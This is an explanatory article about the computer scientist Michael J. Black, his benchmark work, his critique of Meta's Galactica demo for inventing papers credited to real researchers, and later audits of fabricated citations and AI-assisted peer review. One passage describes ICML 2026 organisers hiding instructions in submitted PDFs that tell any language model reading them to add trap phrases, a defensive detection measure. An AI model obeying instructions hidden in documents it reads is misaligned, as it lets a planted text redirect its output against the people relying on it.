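# Michael J. Black on AI hype and responsible research practice

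## Who Michael Black is and where he has spoken

Michael J. Black (born 1962) is an American computer scientist in Tübingen, Germany, who works on computer vision, the study of how to extract information about the world from images and video. He is a founding director, now emeritus, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and in 2026 he became a research executive at Epic Games, the American company that makes the Unreal Engine game-development software. In November 2022 he wrote a Twitter thread about Galactica, a language model for science that Meta had just released with a public demo. The thread became one of the most quoted criticisms of releasing an AI system with large claims and little checking. He has also proposed rules for how researchers publicise and review their work. In both cases he objects to hype, meaning public claims about a system or result that go beyond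 the evidence.

### Career and industry ties

Black completed a PhD at Yale in 1992 on optical flow, which means estimating how each point in an image moves from one video frame to the next. He spent seven years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and ten at Brown University before moving to Tübingen in January 2011 to help found the institute. His group there became known for 3D models of the human body. The most widely used is SMPL, a digital body with adjustable shape and pose that the group trained on thousands of 3D scans of people. In 2015 he proposed the initiative that became Cyber Valley, a network of AI research groups and companies around Stuttgart and Tübingen, and he later served as its spokesperson. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him for his work on optical flow and on modelling people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' announcement,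 *Michael J. Black elected to the U.S. National Academy of Engineering*. He tried Galactica as a working scientist testing a tool for scientists, rather than as a builder of language models.

Black put his thesis code online in 1992, expecting roboticists to want it. Biologists used it to track cells, and film studios used it for painterly effects in *What Dreams May Come* and facial animation in *The Matrix Reloaded*. He told ECCV Daily (*Interview with Michael Black*, 2016) that the experience humbled him, and that he now thought it naive to assume he knew what people would do with his technology. The experience is relevant to his later views about releasing software. It can equally support open release, since strangers found good uses he had never thought of, and caution, since people who release a technology are poor judges of how it will be used.

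Black has extensive ties to industry. In 2013 he co-founded Body Labs, a New York company that licensed body-modelling technology from his lab, and Amazon bought it in 2017. He then worked for Amazon one day a week until December 2021, initially with the rank of vice president. Meshcapade, a second company from his group, started in 2018 and makes animated digital humans using SMPL. Black became its chief scientist in late 2022, again for a fifth of his time. His CV dates the appointment to October, but his staff page, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Michael Black*, dates it to December, so it is unclear whether he held the post when he wrote about Galactica in November.

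The Max Planck Society announced on 18 February 2026 that Epic Games was acquiring Meshcapade and would open an office in Tübingen (*Max Planck spin-off draws Epic Games to Tübingen*). The companies did not disclose the price, according to heise online's *Video recording animations*. Cyber Valley's page *Prof. Michael J. Black* now lists him as Vice President of Digital Human Research at Epic and emeritus director at the institute.

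Black criticises industry publicity, but he has also co-founded two companies, both since sold, and received money from the industry. The conflict-of-interest disclosure on his staff page, which predates the Epic deal, lists research funding from Intel, NVIDIA, Meta and Amazon, and financial interests in Amazon, Meshcapade and Datagen Technologies. His CV records a €50,000 gift from Meta's Reality Labs in December 2021, eleven months before he publicly criticised Meta's model, so any influence it had on him should have made his criticism milder.

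He also takes part in publicity. In the announcement of the Epic deal, he described Meshcapade's products as "foundational models that understand the structure, motion, and physics of the 3D world". "Understand" is a strong claim, and the statement included no measurements to support it. Such language is ordinary for a company sale, but it is relevant to his objections to how other people describe their systems.

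### Two benchmarks for motion

Long before he wrote about hype, Black worked on how to tell whether a method is any good. This is unusually hard for optical flow because no sensor records how far each pixel has moved, and nobody can label every pixel by hand. Black twice helped build a benchmark for the field, a fixed set of test problems with known answers on which researchers can compare their systems.

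The first was the Middlebury benchmark, whose makers published early results in 2007. *A Database and Evaluation Methodology for Optical Flow* (Baker, Scharstein and colleagues, 2009) explains how they measured the true motion in real scenes. They painted objects with a fluorescent texture invisible in ordinary light, moved the scene in small steps, and photographed each step once in visible light and once in ultraviolet. They used the ultraviolet pictures to track the surfaces closely, and gave the algorithms under test only the ordinary pictures. Other sequences came from computer graphics, stereo photographs of still scenes, and high-speed video with some frames held back.

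The team published the answers for 12 data sets so that researchers could tune their methods, and kept nearly all the answers for another 12 secret. Researchers upload their results to a website that scores and ranks them. The main score is the endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the estimated and the true motion, averaged over the image. If a method estimates a movement of (u, v) and the truth is (u\*, v\*), the error at that pixel is √((u − u\*)² + (v − v\*)²). The site also scores difficult areas separately, such as the edges of moving objects and areas without texture.

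By 2012 the website listed 73 methods, and the best were so close that a small change on one sequence could reshuffle the ranking. That year Butler, Wulff and colleagues, including Black, therefore introduced a harder test, MPI-Sintel, in *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation*. They made it from *Sintel*, an animated short whose makers had released all their graphics files, so they could calculate the true motion of every pixel. The test has 1,628 frames with known motion, about a hundred times as many as Middlebury. The team rendered each scene three ways, from flat colours to full shading with blur and fog, to find out which complication made a method fail.

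Methods with errors under half a pixel on Middlebury had errors of about 10 pixels on Sintel. Some of that twentyfold increase comes from faster motion, which exceeds 100 pixels per frame in Sintel but reaches only about 35 in Middlebury. Where a point was visible in one frame and hidden in the next, errors on Sintel passed 40 pixels. A researcher in 2012 who advertised a high Middlebury rank as evidence of good performance on film would therefore have been making a doubtful claim, even if the rank was accurate.

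Butler and colleagues also guarded against cheating. The film's files were public, so someone could in principle have worked out the secret answers and submitted them. So the team slightly shifted the camera and scenery in two test sequences. An honest method they tried had an error of 1.48 pixels on the original versions and 1.63 on the altered ones, while submitting the original answers would have given an error of 2.78.

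### "Secrets of Optical Flow"

*Secrets of Optical Flow Estimation and Their Principles* (Sun, Roth and Black, 2010) examined why optical flow methods were improving. Accuracy on the Middlebury benchmark had risen steadily, yet most methods still resembled one that Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck had published in 1981. New papers tended to change the mathematical model, the procedure for solving it and the programming details all at once, so nobody could be sure which change had helped.

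Horn and Schunck's approach is to search for the set of motions that makes a single quantity, called the energy, as small as possible:

E = Σ ρ(brightness mismatch) + λ Σ ρ(difference between neighbouring motions)

The first sum penalises motions that match a pixel to one of different brightness in the next frame. The second penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, and λ sets the balance between the two. Horn and Schunck squared the errors, which gives large errors much more weight than small ones. In an early contribution, Black and his thesis adviser, P. Anandan, used a penalty ρ that grows more slowly, so that a few bad pixels cannot spoil the result.

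Sun and colleagues reprogrammed these old models with current techniques and submitted them to Middlebury. These are the average errors on the test set, in pixels:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Horn and Schunck, 2008 implementation | 0.872 |
| Horn and Schunck, new implementation | 0.501 |
| Black and Anandan, 2008 implementation | 0.746 |
| Black and Anandan, new implementation | 0.530 |
| "Classic-C", an old-style model with a milder penalty | 0.408 |
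| "Adaptive", a leading published method of the time | 0.401 |
| "Classic+NL", the authors' final method | 0.319 |

The error of Horn and Schunck's 1981 model fell by more than 40 percent with no change to its formula, closing almost four fifths of the gap between the 2008 version and Adaptive. The weak 2008 figures came from an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, so they were correcting their own baseline. The new version of Horn and Schunck's method also had a lower error than the new version of Black's, although Black's kept the better average rank across the individual tests.

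However, "implementation" here includes filtering the images first to reduce the effect of changing light. Without that step, the test error of the Horn and Schunck method goes back up to 0.759, so most of its gain depended on preparing the images. Without the filter, Classic-C did slightly better on the training sequences (0.288 against 0.298) but far worse on the secret test set (0.726 against 0.408). Anyone who had looked only at the public answers would have dropped one of the most useful parts.

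Next the authors took Classic-C as a baseline, changed one thing at a time, and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each change had a consistent effect across the eight training sequences. Of fifteen changes to the model and the solving procedure, only three made a significant difference. Two were small improvements. The third, removing a median filter that replaces each estimated motion with the middle value from its neighbourhood, raised the error from 0.298 to 0.352. Eight sequences is a small sample, and the evidence for the two improvements is weaker than it looks, because fifteen tests can be expected to produce an occasional false positive. Combining the two improvements significantly reduced the training error, to 0.285, but the test error barely moved, from 0.408 to 0.406.

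The most important finding was that the median filter made the answers more accurate but raised the energy, which the method is meant to lower. On one sequence the energy was about 502,000 with the filter and 449,000 without it. Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers who used the filter were in effect solving a different problem from the one they had written down. The group worked out a formula for that problem, with an extra term linking each pixel to a wide neighbourhood, and then improved it by giving more weight to neighbours that probably belong to the same surface. The resulting method, Classic+NL, ranked first on Middlebury in March 2010.

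So new models and implementation details were harder to separate than the question implied. Better engineering explained most of the gain in the old methods, but one piece of that engineering was an unacknowledged change of model, and a properly stated version of that change brought a further drop in error of about a fifth. Sun, Roth and Black released their code. Their longer version, *A Quantitative Analysis of Current Practices in Optical Flow Estimation* (2014), tested the methods on Middlebury, Sintel and a third benchmark, KITTI, without retuning them for each. The 2010 paper later won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which goes to conference papers that still matter after ten years, as Cyber Valley reported in *Michael J. Black awarded major "test of time" prize* (2020).

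### Language models, preprints and peer review

A benchmark like Middlebury has one correct motion for every pixel, but written text rarely comes with correct answers to check it against, which matters for a system like Galactica. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training rewards continuations that resemble the training text. True statements are often likely continuations, so the output is often right, but nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the world. For example, references have a regular form that a model can fill in with real authors, a believable title and a plausible year, even when the work does not exist. Such a citation is usually called a fabricated reference.

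Science has its own slow procedure for checking text. Authors often begin by posting a preprint, a version that anyone can read before other researchers have assessed it. They also send the paper to a journal or conference, where editors or organisers pass it to reviewers in the same field. The reviewers criticise it, ask for changes and recommend whether to accept it. In computer vision the main venues are conferences such as CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, where researchers present their accepted papers. The Middlebury paper is a typical case. Microsoft released it as a technical report in December 2009. A journal received it that month and accepted the version by Baker, Scharstein and colleagues (2010) the following September. During those nine months anyone, including journalists, could read and cite the paper while the journal was still reviewing it.

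Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, so acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. They can still improve a paper a good deal. Sun and colleagues thanked their reviewers for pointing out how the extra term in "Secrets" related to existing work on image processing, a connection close to the paper's central idea. In *Publications*, his old list of papers at Brown University, Black labels guest editorials and a reply "not peer reviewed".

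### The public record

Black has commented on hype mostly in short posts. The Galactica thread appeared on Twitter, now X. He has written at greater length on his blog, and he has proposed motions at the meetings where CVPR attendees vote on the conference's rules. He also posts on Bluesky, where a June 2025 post opens a thread linking to all the projects he was involved in at that year's CVPR (Black, 2025).

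On the same account, he reposted a video about using a single image to reconstruct how a person handles an object. Both posts are ordinary research news, so he uses social media for more than criticising hype.

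## His test of Galactica and the dispute over its release

Meta released Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Researchers could download the models, and anyone could type a request into a public web demo. Meta advertised the model as able to "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code (quoted in VentureBeat (2023)). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a launch-day tweet, writing that the model "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" in response to whatever a user typed. The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman reproduced the tweet on his blog (Gelman (2022), *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*).

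### The model and its scores

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented Galactica as a remedy for information overload. Search engines point scientists to documents, but scientists still have to read them and combine what they find. They argued that a language model could itself find connections between papers and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

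The team trained five models, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training text contained 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83 percent of them from 48 million papers and the rest mostly from computer code, reference works, and databases of molecules and proteins. Other developers were using far more text, much of it unfiltered web pages. The Meta team expected a smaller, carefully chosen collection to work better for science.

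Galactica's treatment of citations matters most for what followed. Before training, Taylor and colleagues replaced each citation in the papers with the title of the cited work and its first author's surname, set between special markers. The model therefore learned to write a reference piece by piece, as it writes any other text. The team also tried identifying each paper by a code of letters and digits. Titles led to more correct citations, but they also made the smaller models more prone to hallucination, meaning false or invented output. The team chose titles. It also chose to test how well the model could do without looking anything up, although it saw a strong case for adding a search step later.

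These are some of the results for the largest model:

| Test | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 named equations | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU (multiple choice) | 41.3% | Chinchilla: 35.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8%; Minerva, a PaLM with extra mathematical training: 33.6% |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical research) | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
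| TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness) | 26% | OPT: 21% |
| Citing the source of a machine-learning concept | 51.9% | Best search system: 30.9% |
| Citing the source of a concept from another field | 69.1% | Best search system: 17.3% |
| Citing the work that a real passage cites | 36.6% | Best search system: 8.2% |

Galactica beat the search systems on citations by a wide margin. But a search system picks from an index of existing papers, so even its wrong answers are real papers, whereas Galactica can cite papers that do not exist. The accuracy figures count both nonexistent papers and real papers that the author did not cite as errors. The 36.6 percent in the last row therefore does not show how many of the other 63.4 percent were fabricated.

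Writing a whole article is also harder than any task in the table. The test questions have known answers, but someone who requests a survey article gets dozens of statements with no answer key, and errors add up over the length of the text. If each reference had a 69.1 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of ten would be entirely right about one time in forty.

Two of the other scores also need careful interpretation. The team had included training questions from PubMedQA in the corpus, so the model had been trained on similar questions. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring whether the output is true, and Galactica did better on it than its rivals but still badly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged this and inferred that selecting the training text carefully does not solve the problem. They left checking the output to future work and called it critical for any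 production use. Their evidence fell well short of supporting the claims in LeCun's tweet.

### Black's thread

Black tried the demo on subjects from his own work and posted the results on Twitter. "I asked #Galactica about some things I know about and I'm troubled," he began, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*. He said the output was in all cases "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", and added, "I think it's dangerous."

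AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* describes what Black typed. One of his requests was about estimating realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video, a topic close to the centre of his field. He knows many of the people who work on it. The demo returned what he called "a fictitious paper and associated GitHub repository" (GitHub is a site where programmers publish code). The named author, Albert Pumarola, was a real researcher at Meta's Reality Labs. Black also received the abstract of a second nonexistent paper, attributed to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google.

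Both names were plausible, so the references were likely to mislead. A newcomer would have had no reason to suspect them until a search for the paper or the code found nothing, and Black expected that many people would not search. He predicted a "mess" in which Alldieck and Pumarola would get citations for papers they had not written, and other researchers would then cite those papers in real ones.

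Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* quoted the more general part of Black's thread. He wrote that Galactica "offers authoritative-sounding science that isn't grounded in the scientific method" and added, "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science." He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes". He also joked that this might lead to fake reviews of fake papers, then to fake letters of reference for fake academics at fake universities, after which he could retire.

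According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Black called Galactica an interesting research project but said it was dangerous and not useful for doing science, even as a writing aid. He objected to offering it to scientists as a tool.

Put in order, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Galactica reproduces the statistical patterns of scientific writing, and nobody has done the science behind the sentences.
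2. The result is fluent and sounds authoritative, so readers will find it hard to tell from real science.
3. Some of it will get into real submissions, and other researchers will read it, believe it and cite it.
4. A warning on the demo will not prevent this.
5. Releasing Galactica as a tool for scientists is therefore dangerous.

The opening claim follows from how developers train language models, as Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, also pointed out in a letter to his readers (Ng (2022), *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*). The output can still be correct, and Galactica wrote about two thirds of the equations correctly.

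Whether readers can tell the difference depends on the reader and on the error. Black could tell because he knew the literature. His clearest examples are also the easiest kind of error to catch, since anyone can look up a title in a minute. Errors in explaining a method are harder to spot. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* describes asking the demo to explain concepts from the writers' own research. The demo used the right jargon but got details wrong, such as attributing features of one algorithm to a related one. The article concludes that if only experts can check a tool's explanations, the tool is no use for explaining things to anyone else.

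AI Business reports that the demo showed this fine print with every result: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Black thought this warning inadequate. He wrote that Pandora's box was open and that "we won't be able to stuff the text back in". This is the best part of his argument, because the person who types the request sees the warning on the web page, but someone who later reads the text in a manuscript does not. The warning can help a careful author but not the readers whom a careless author misleads.

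Whether the text would in fact spread through the literature was a prediction, and nobody could test it in November 2022.

Several other critics reached similar conclusions. According to The Decoder, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of a "tipping point" in the spread of misinformation, and the linguist Emily Bender objected that language models have no access to truth. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who called Galactica "a random bullshit generator".

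### How much the test can establish

Black's trial was informal. He chose the questions himself, asked only a few, and set no rule in advance for what would count as "wrong or biased". But the demo gave him two non-existent papers under real names, which is enough to prove that it could fabricate references in response to an ordinary scientific request. He was asking for the kind of help that Meta had advertised, not posing a trick question.

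His trial cannot show how often Galactica gave bad answers. Even if he had drawn five questions at random from everything scientists might ask, and all five answers had been bad, a failure rate as low as about 55 percent would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. His questions were also not random. Experts tend to ask about narrow topics, where a model has had few training examples and the expert notices every slip. This is a demanding but fair test of a scientific tool, but "in all cases" applies only to the questions he asked.

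Other people got better results. One commenter on Gelman's blog pasted an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers, and its account of the basic idea is sound. The blog post *Generating research papers reveals our cliches* discusses a Galactica text about a planned study of the harms of machine vision. The blogger thought a passage on likely difficulties was not exactly wrong, but more like the work of a new master's student than of a researcher. The blogger agreed that the invented facts and references were dangerous, but still saw some promise in the tool. Neither example comes from a systematic test, a weakness they share with Black's. Together with his, they suggest that the model did passably on familiar or general material and failed on specifics. This could be riskier than consistent failure, because a few good answers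 encourage people to stop checking.

### Withdrawal and LeCun's defence

The demo went offline early on Thursday 17 November, two days after the launch. Papers with Code, the Meta group that had built Galactica, thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", while the models remained available to researchers. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

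Accounts of why the demo was withdrawn differ somewhat, though they could all be true. LeCun wrote in the comments on Gelman's post that the team, distraught at the reaction, had made the decision without pressure from management or the publicity department. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the demo was withdrawn so that it would not mislead people. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to the model's hallucinations and disappointing performance. The withdrawal only partly addressed Black's concern, since anyone with the right hardware could still download a model and generate the same kind of text.

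Among other defenses, LeCun said Galactica was a research project, not a product, and that the team had put it online so that people could find its weaknesses. This is a fair answer to anyone who accused Meta of selling defective goods, but it does not address what Meta had told people to expect. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that when LeCun complained about the "quick trials" critics were posting, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that in that case the demo's home page should not have invited people to submit titles for wiki articles. Gelman argued that if the aim was to find weaknesses, people who found them were doing what the team had asked.

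LeCun also said that Galactica was for helping scientists write. He compared it to a predictive keyboard and, according to The Decoder, to a driving assistant in a car. An expert who uses it this way stays responsible for every sentence and can throw out the bad ones, as Black did with the fictitious papers. This is LeCun's best reply, because most of the harm would not occur with this use. But it relies on authors to check everything, and a tool that saves effort appeals most to people who want to check less. The launch tweet had also described a different use, promising that Galactica would produce a whole paper.

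Black returned to the idea of a writing aid in a thread on 3 December, the opening post of which Upcarta reproduces. He called it a misconception that doing science is separate from writing about it and that a machine could take over the writing. After more than 300 papers, he assured readers that the two "can't be separated". If he is right, even an accurate Galactica would take away some of the thinking that scientists do while they write. But his claim rests on experience, and it probably holds better for an argument or a discussion section than for a formula or a list of references. This objection is also separate from his November one, which concerned false text.

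The third defence was that the feared misuse of large language models had largely not happened. LeCun made this point, according to Ng's summary, and The Decoder likewise noted that similarly powerful models were already freely available without any visible flood of fake news. This was reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it had less bearing on Black, who was describing a less visible problem that could arise without malice. An author in a hurry copies a reference that looks right, and a few more authors copy it from the first.

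For the same reason, LeCun's comparison with kitchen knives doesn't apply to Black, who had asked Galactica a question about computer vision. LeCun was answering people who had prompted the demo to describe the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass. He argued that banning Galactica for that would be like banning knives because someone might stab a person with one.

### Release before evaluation

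Ng took a position between the two. He called the research impressive, praised the team for responding quickly, and asked for less vitriol towards people who were trying to do their best. But he would have preferred Meta to hold back the demo until someone had assessed it more thoroughly. He suggested trials with a limited group of users, so that outsiders could confirm the tool was useful and the developers could look for ways to reduce harm. He also thought it reasonable to hold a large company with Meta's record to a higher standard. He noted that Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism.

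In his proposal, Ng accepts Black's concern but not Black's verdict. He said he did not know whether a tool like Galactica would do more good than harm, and that the field had no robust framework for weighing the two. A developer who runs a trial still has to make the hard decision about what result would justify a release.

When Meta released its Llama language model in February 2023, it restricted access by requiring researchers to fill in a form. LeCun said this was because of how Galactica had been received. People had thrown "vitriol at our face", he wrote, and had said that Galactica would destroy the fabric of society. A week later someone leaked Llama's weights, the files needed to run it, as VentureBeat recounts. Such a form limits who can use a model, at least for a while, but doesn't show how often the model's output is false.

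Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, gave a frank account a year after the launch, in remarks that Willison (2023) reposted. Eight people had built the model, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project. They had taken on too much, he wrote, and "lost situational awareness at launch" when they put a base model online without checking it first. A base model has been trained only to predict text, without later training to make its answers more helpful or reliable. The team had posted four disclaimers about hallucination and assumed that people would take the demo in good faith. It also wanted to see what scientists would ask and use their requests in further training.

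Taylor's account supports the criticism that Meta released the demo too early, and it makes carelessness under pressure a likelier explanation than indifference. He still thought journalists had been unfair to test the model outside its domain, but added that "we should have known better". His complaint does not apply to Black, whose question was well within the domain. Pineau, speaking at about the same time, blamed people's expectations more. She called the launch "low-key", said that people had wrongly treated a research project as a product, and maintained, without giving figures, that Galactica hallucinated less than other models.

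The team could have produced some figures itself with fairly little work. In one experiment, Taylor and colleagues had counted how often each reference the model predicted appeared in the training corpus, to see whether the model was biased toward famous papers. The same count could have flagged titles that never appeared there. If they had generated a few hundred articles before the launch and checked every reference this way, they could have published a rough fabrication rate beside the benchmark scores. Some real papers would also have been flagged, because the corpus contained only open-access work, but a person could have checked the flagged titles by hand.

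## His prediction of fake science, checked against later evidence

Black warned of "deep scientific fakes", predicting that false text would slip unnoticed into real papers, that authors would copy its made-up citations, and that nobody would be able to take it back. He joked that the reviews would be fake too. He was writing about Galactica, but researchers have since measured these problems in papers written when many other language models were in use.

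### Generated text in real papers

The Decoder quoted Black as writing that Galactica's text "will slip into real scientific submissions." Fabricated references are the easiest sign of this to count, because a reader can check whether a cited work exists but can rarely prove who or what wrote a sentence.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest independent count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a free library of biomedical articles. The team searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to discard references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remainder on Google Scholar. Such searches miss some real works, so an unmatched title does not prove fabrication. The share of unmatched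 titles had been fairly stable until late 2022, so the team treated that share as background error and counted only the excess above it.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv (about one in 250), 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Projecting these trends to December gave 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

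A rise in fabricated references after 2022 doesn't prove that language models caused it, but arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of language-model use also had more fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, enough to account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. His team used AI to check 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in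 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits' estimates differ widely. Even for early 2026, the Columbia figures imply only about one fabricated reference in 7,000, while Zhao and colleagues had estimated one in 370 for the same library the previous August. The Columbia figure is best read as a minimum, because the team left out references without a PubMed identifier and, as Practical Neurology points out, didn't estimate how many fabricated references it had missed, only how many of those it flagged were truly fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. The Columbia team did not establish a cause either. It listed careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers, as possibilities.

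The rates per paper are higher at computer science conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to match cited titles in papers from three language-processing conferences, then checked the unmatched ones by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education were ordinary mistakes. The count for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, comes from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software and so benefits when people think the problem is serious. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's data.

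| Papers | Who counted | Share with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2025 | Columbia team | 0.2% |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | Columbia team | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 1.1% (53 of 4,841) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | Independent researchers | about 1.7% (about 300 of 17,842) |
| SIGCSE TS 2026 (computing education) | Independent researchers | 2.3% |

Few of these papers look entirely fake. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Authors seem to be accepting a few bad suggestions among many good ones. Black's phrase "slip into" describes this better than "deep scientific fakes" does. However, none of these audits would detect an invented study with correct references.

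### Whether anyone notices

Topaz began his audit after missing a fabricated reference in his own commentary. He had used a chatbot to polish the text and, knowing the risk, had checked the references himself. A journal editor still queried one, and it turned out not to exist, Topaz told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

Moderators and reviewers also miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The team also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published journal versions.

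But software can look up a title almost instantly. The Chinese journalists 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that, according to a spokesperson, the *Science* family of journals already used automated checks and had so far found no fabricated references in its published papers. Black was right that people would overlook false references, mainly because few people look them up. A real paper cited for something it doesn't show is much harder to catch, and Zhao and colleagues think this problem is more common.

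Generated prose is also hard to identify reliably. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) describes a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The detectors often classed reviews as machine-written when people had written them and only polished them with a language model. Even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations at a large conference. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper. This suggests that reviewers would miss many errors in generated text, though the experiment did not test whether they could recognise such text.

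### Credit for papers nobody wrote

Journals have since published articles that falsely credit real researchers, as the Galactica demo did with two. Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by editors of a higher-education journal were nonexistent or had wrong details, and that some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. Topaz described a 2025 paper in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated and attributed to real specialists.

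Zhao and colleagues measured who gets false credit from fabricated references. Language models also invent many of the author names, so names in fabricated references were 22.2 percent less likely to match a real researcher's profile. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The false credit therefore tends to go to people who are already prominent.

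There is less evidence that later authors copy these references. Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the fabricated works, and that some appear in systematic reviews, the structured surveys of evidence that doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. Neither finding proves copying, because a language model can give the same plausible title to two authors independently. Zhao and colleagues may also have missed some copying, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing it. A fabricated reference that had spread widely enough could therefore be left out of their count.

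### Machine-written reviews

Black was joking about fake reviews of fake papers, but one case is close to what he described. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an American high-school student's paper that contained fabricated references, and the retraction notice mentioned evidence of manipulated peer review. 李 and 梅 report that the journal refused to give details, so it is unclear whether AI had any part in the reviews.

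The best evidence about ordinary reviewing comes from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers were banned from using language models at all. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Kim and colleagues could assign one of these policies at random where authors and reviewers had accepted either.

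To catch anyone who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model that read the file to include two phrases, chosen at random from about 170,000, in its output. The hidden instructions exposed about 1.5 percent of roughly 53,000 reviews, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the ban. In a later anonymous survey that excluded people already caught, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed only 52.2 percent of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

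These figures measure different things. The trap misses anyone who pastes in the text without the hidden instructions or deletes the planted phrases. The survey relied on honest answers from 1,486 volunteers. Pangram's remaining 47.8 percent includes "mixed" reviews, and some of those reviewers may have used AI only to polish their wording. Banned use was almost certainly far more common than 1.5 percent, but the true figure is uncertain. Pangram also estimated that about 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this estimate and notes that it was not peer-reviewed.

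Reviewers' use of language models could still be harmless if their judgments stayed the same. Papers randomly moved to the ban got an average score of 3.31 out of 6, against 3.32 for those left under the looser policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 percent. However, the looser policy changed only roughly one review in eight. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the looser policy. If using a language model raised a reviewer's score by half a point, the group average would rise by only about 0.06, which is within the 0.07 margin of error for the comparison of those reviewers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two policies barely affects scores, but weak evidence about how a language model affects an individual review.

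### Taking it back

Several journals have retracted papers over fabricated references. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain nine months after publishing it. According to 李 and 梅, its two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. A paper on fertility in Hong Kong was retracted in December 2025, two months after publication.

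Such cases are rare. When the Columbia team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the 2,810 affected papers, so only about 45 had been corrected or retracted. A retraction doesn't remove the false reference from papers that have copied it, or from text that developers have already collected to train new models. Black's claim is too strong for individual papers, but so far it describes the literature as a whole fairly well.

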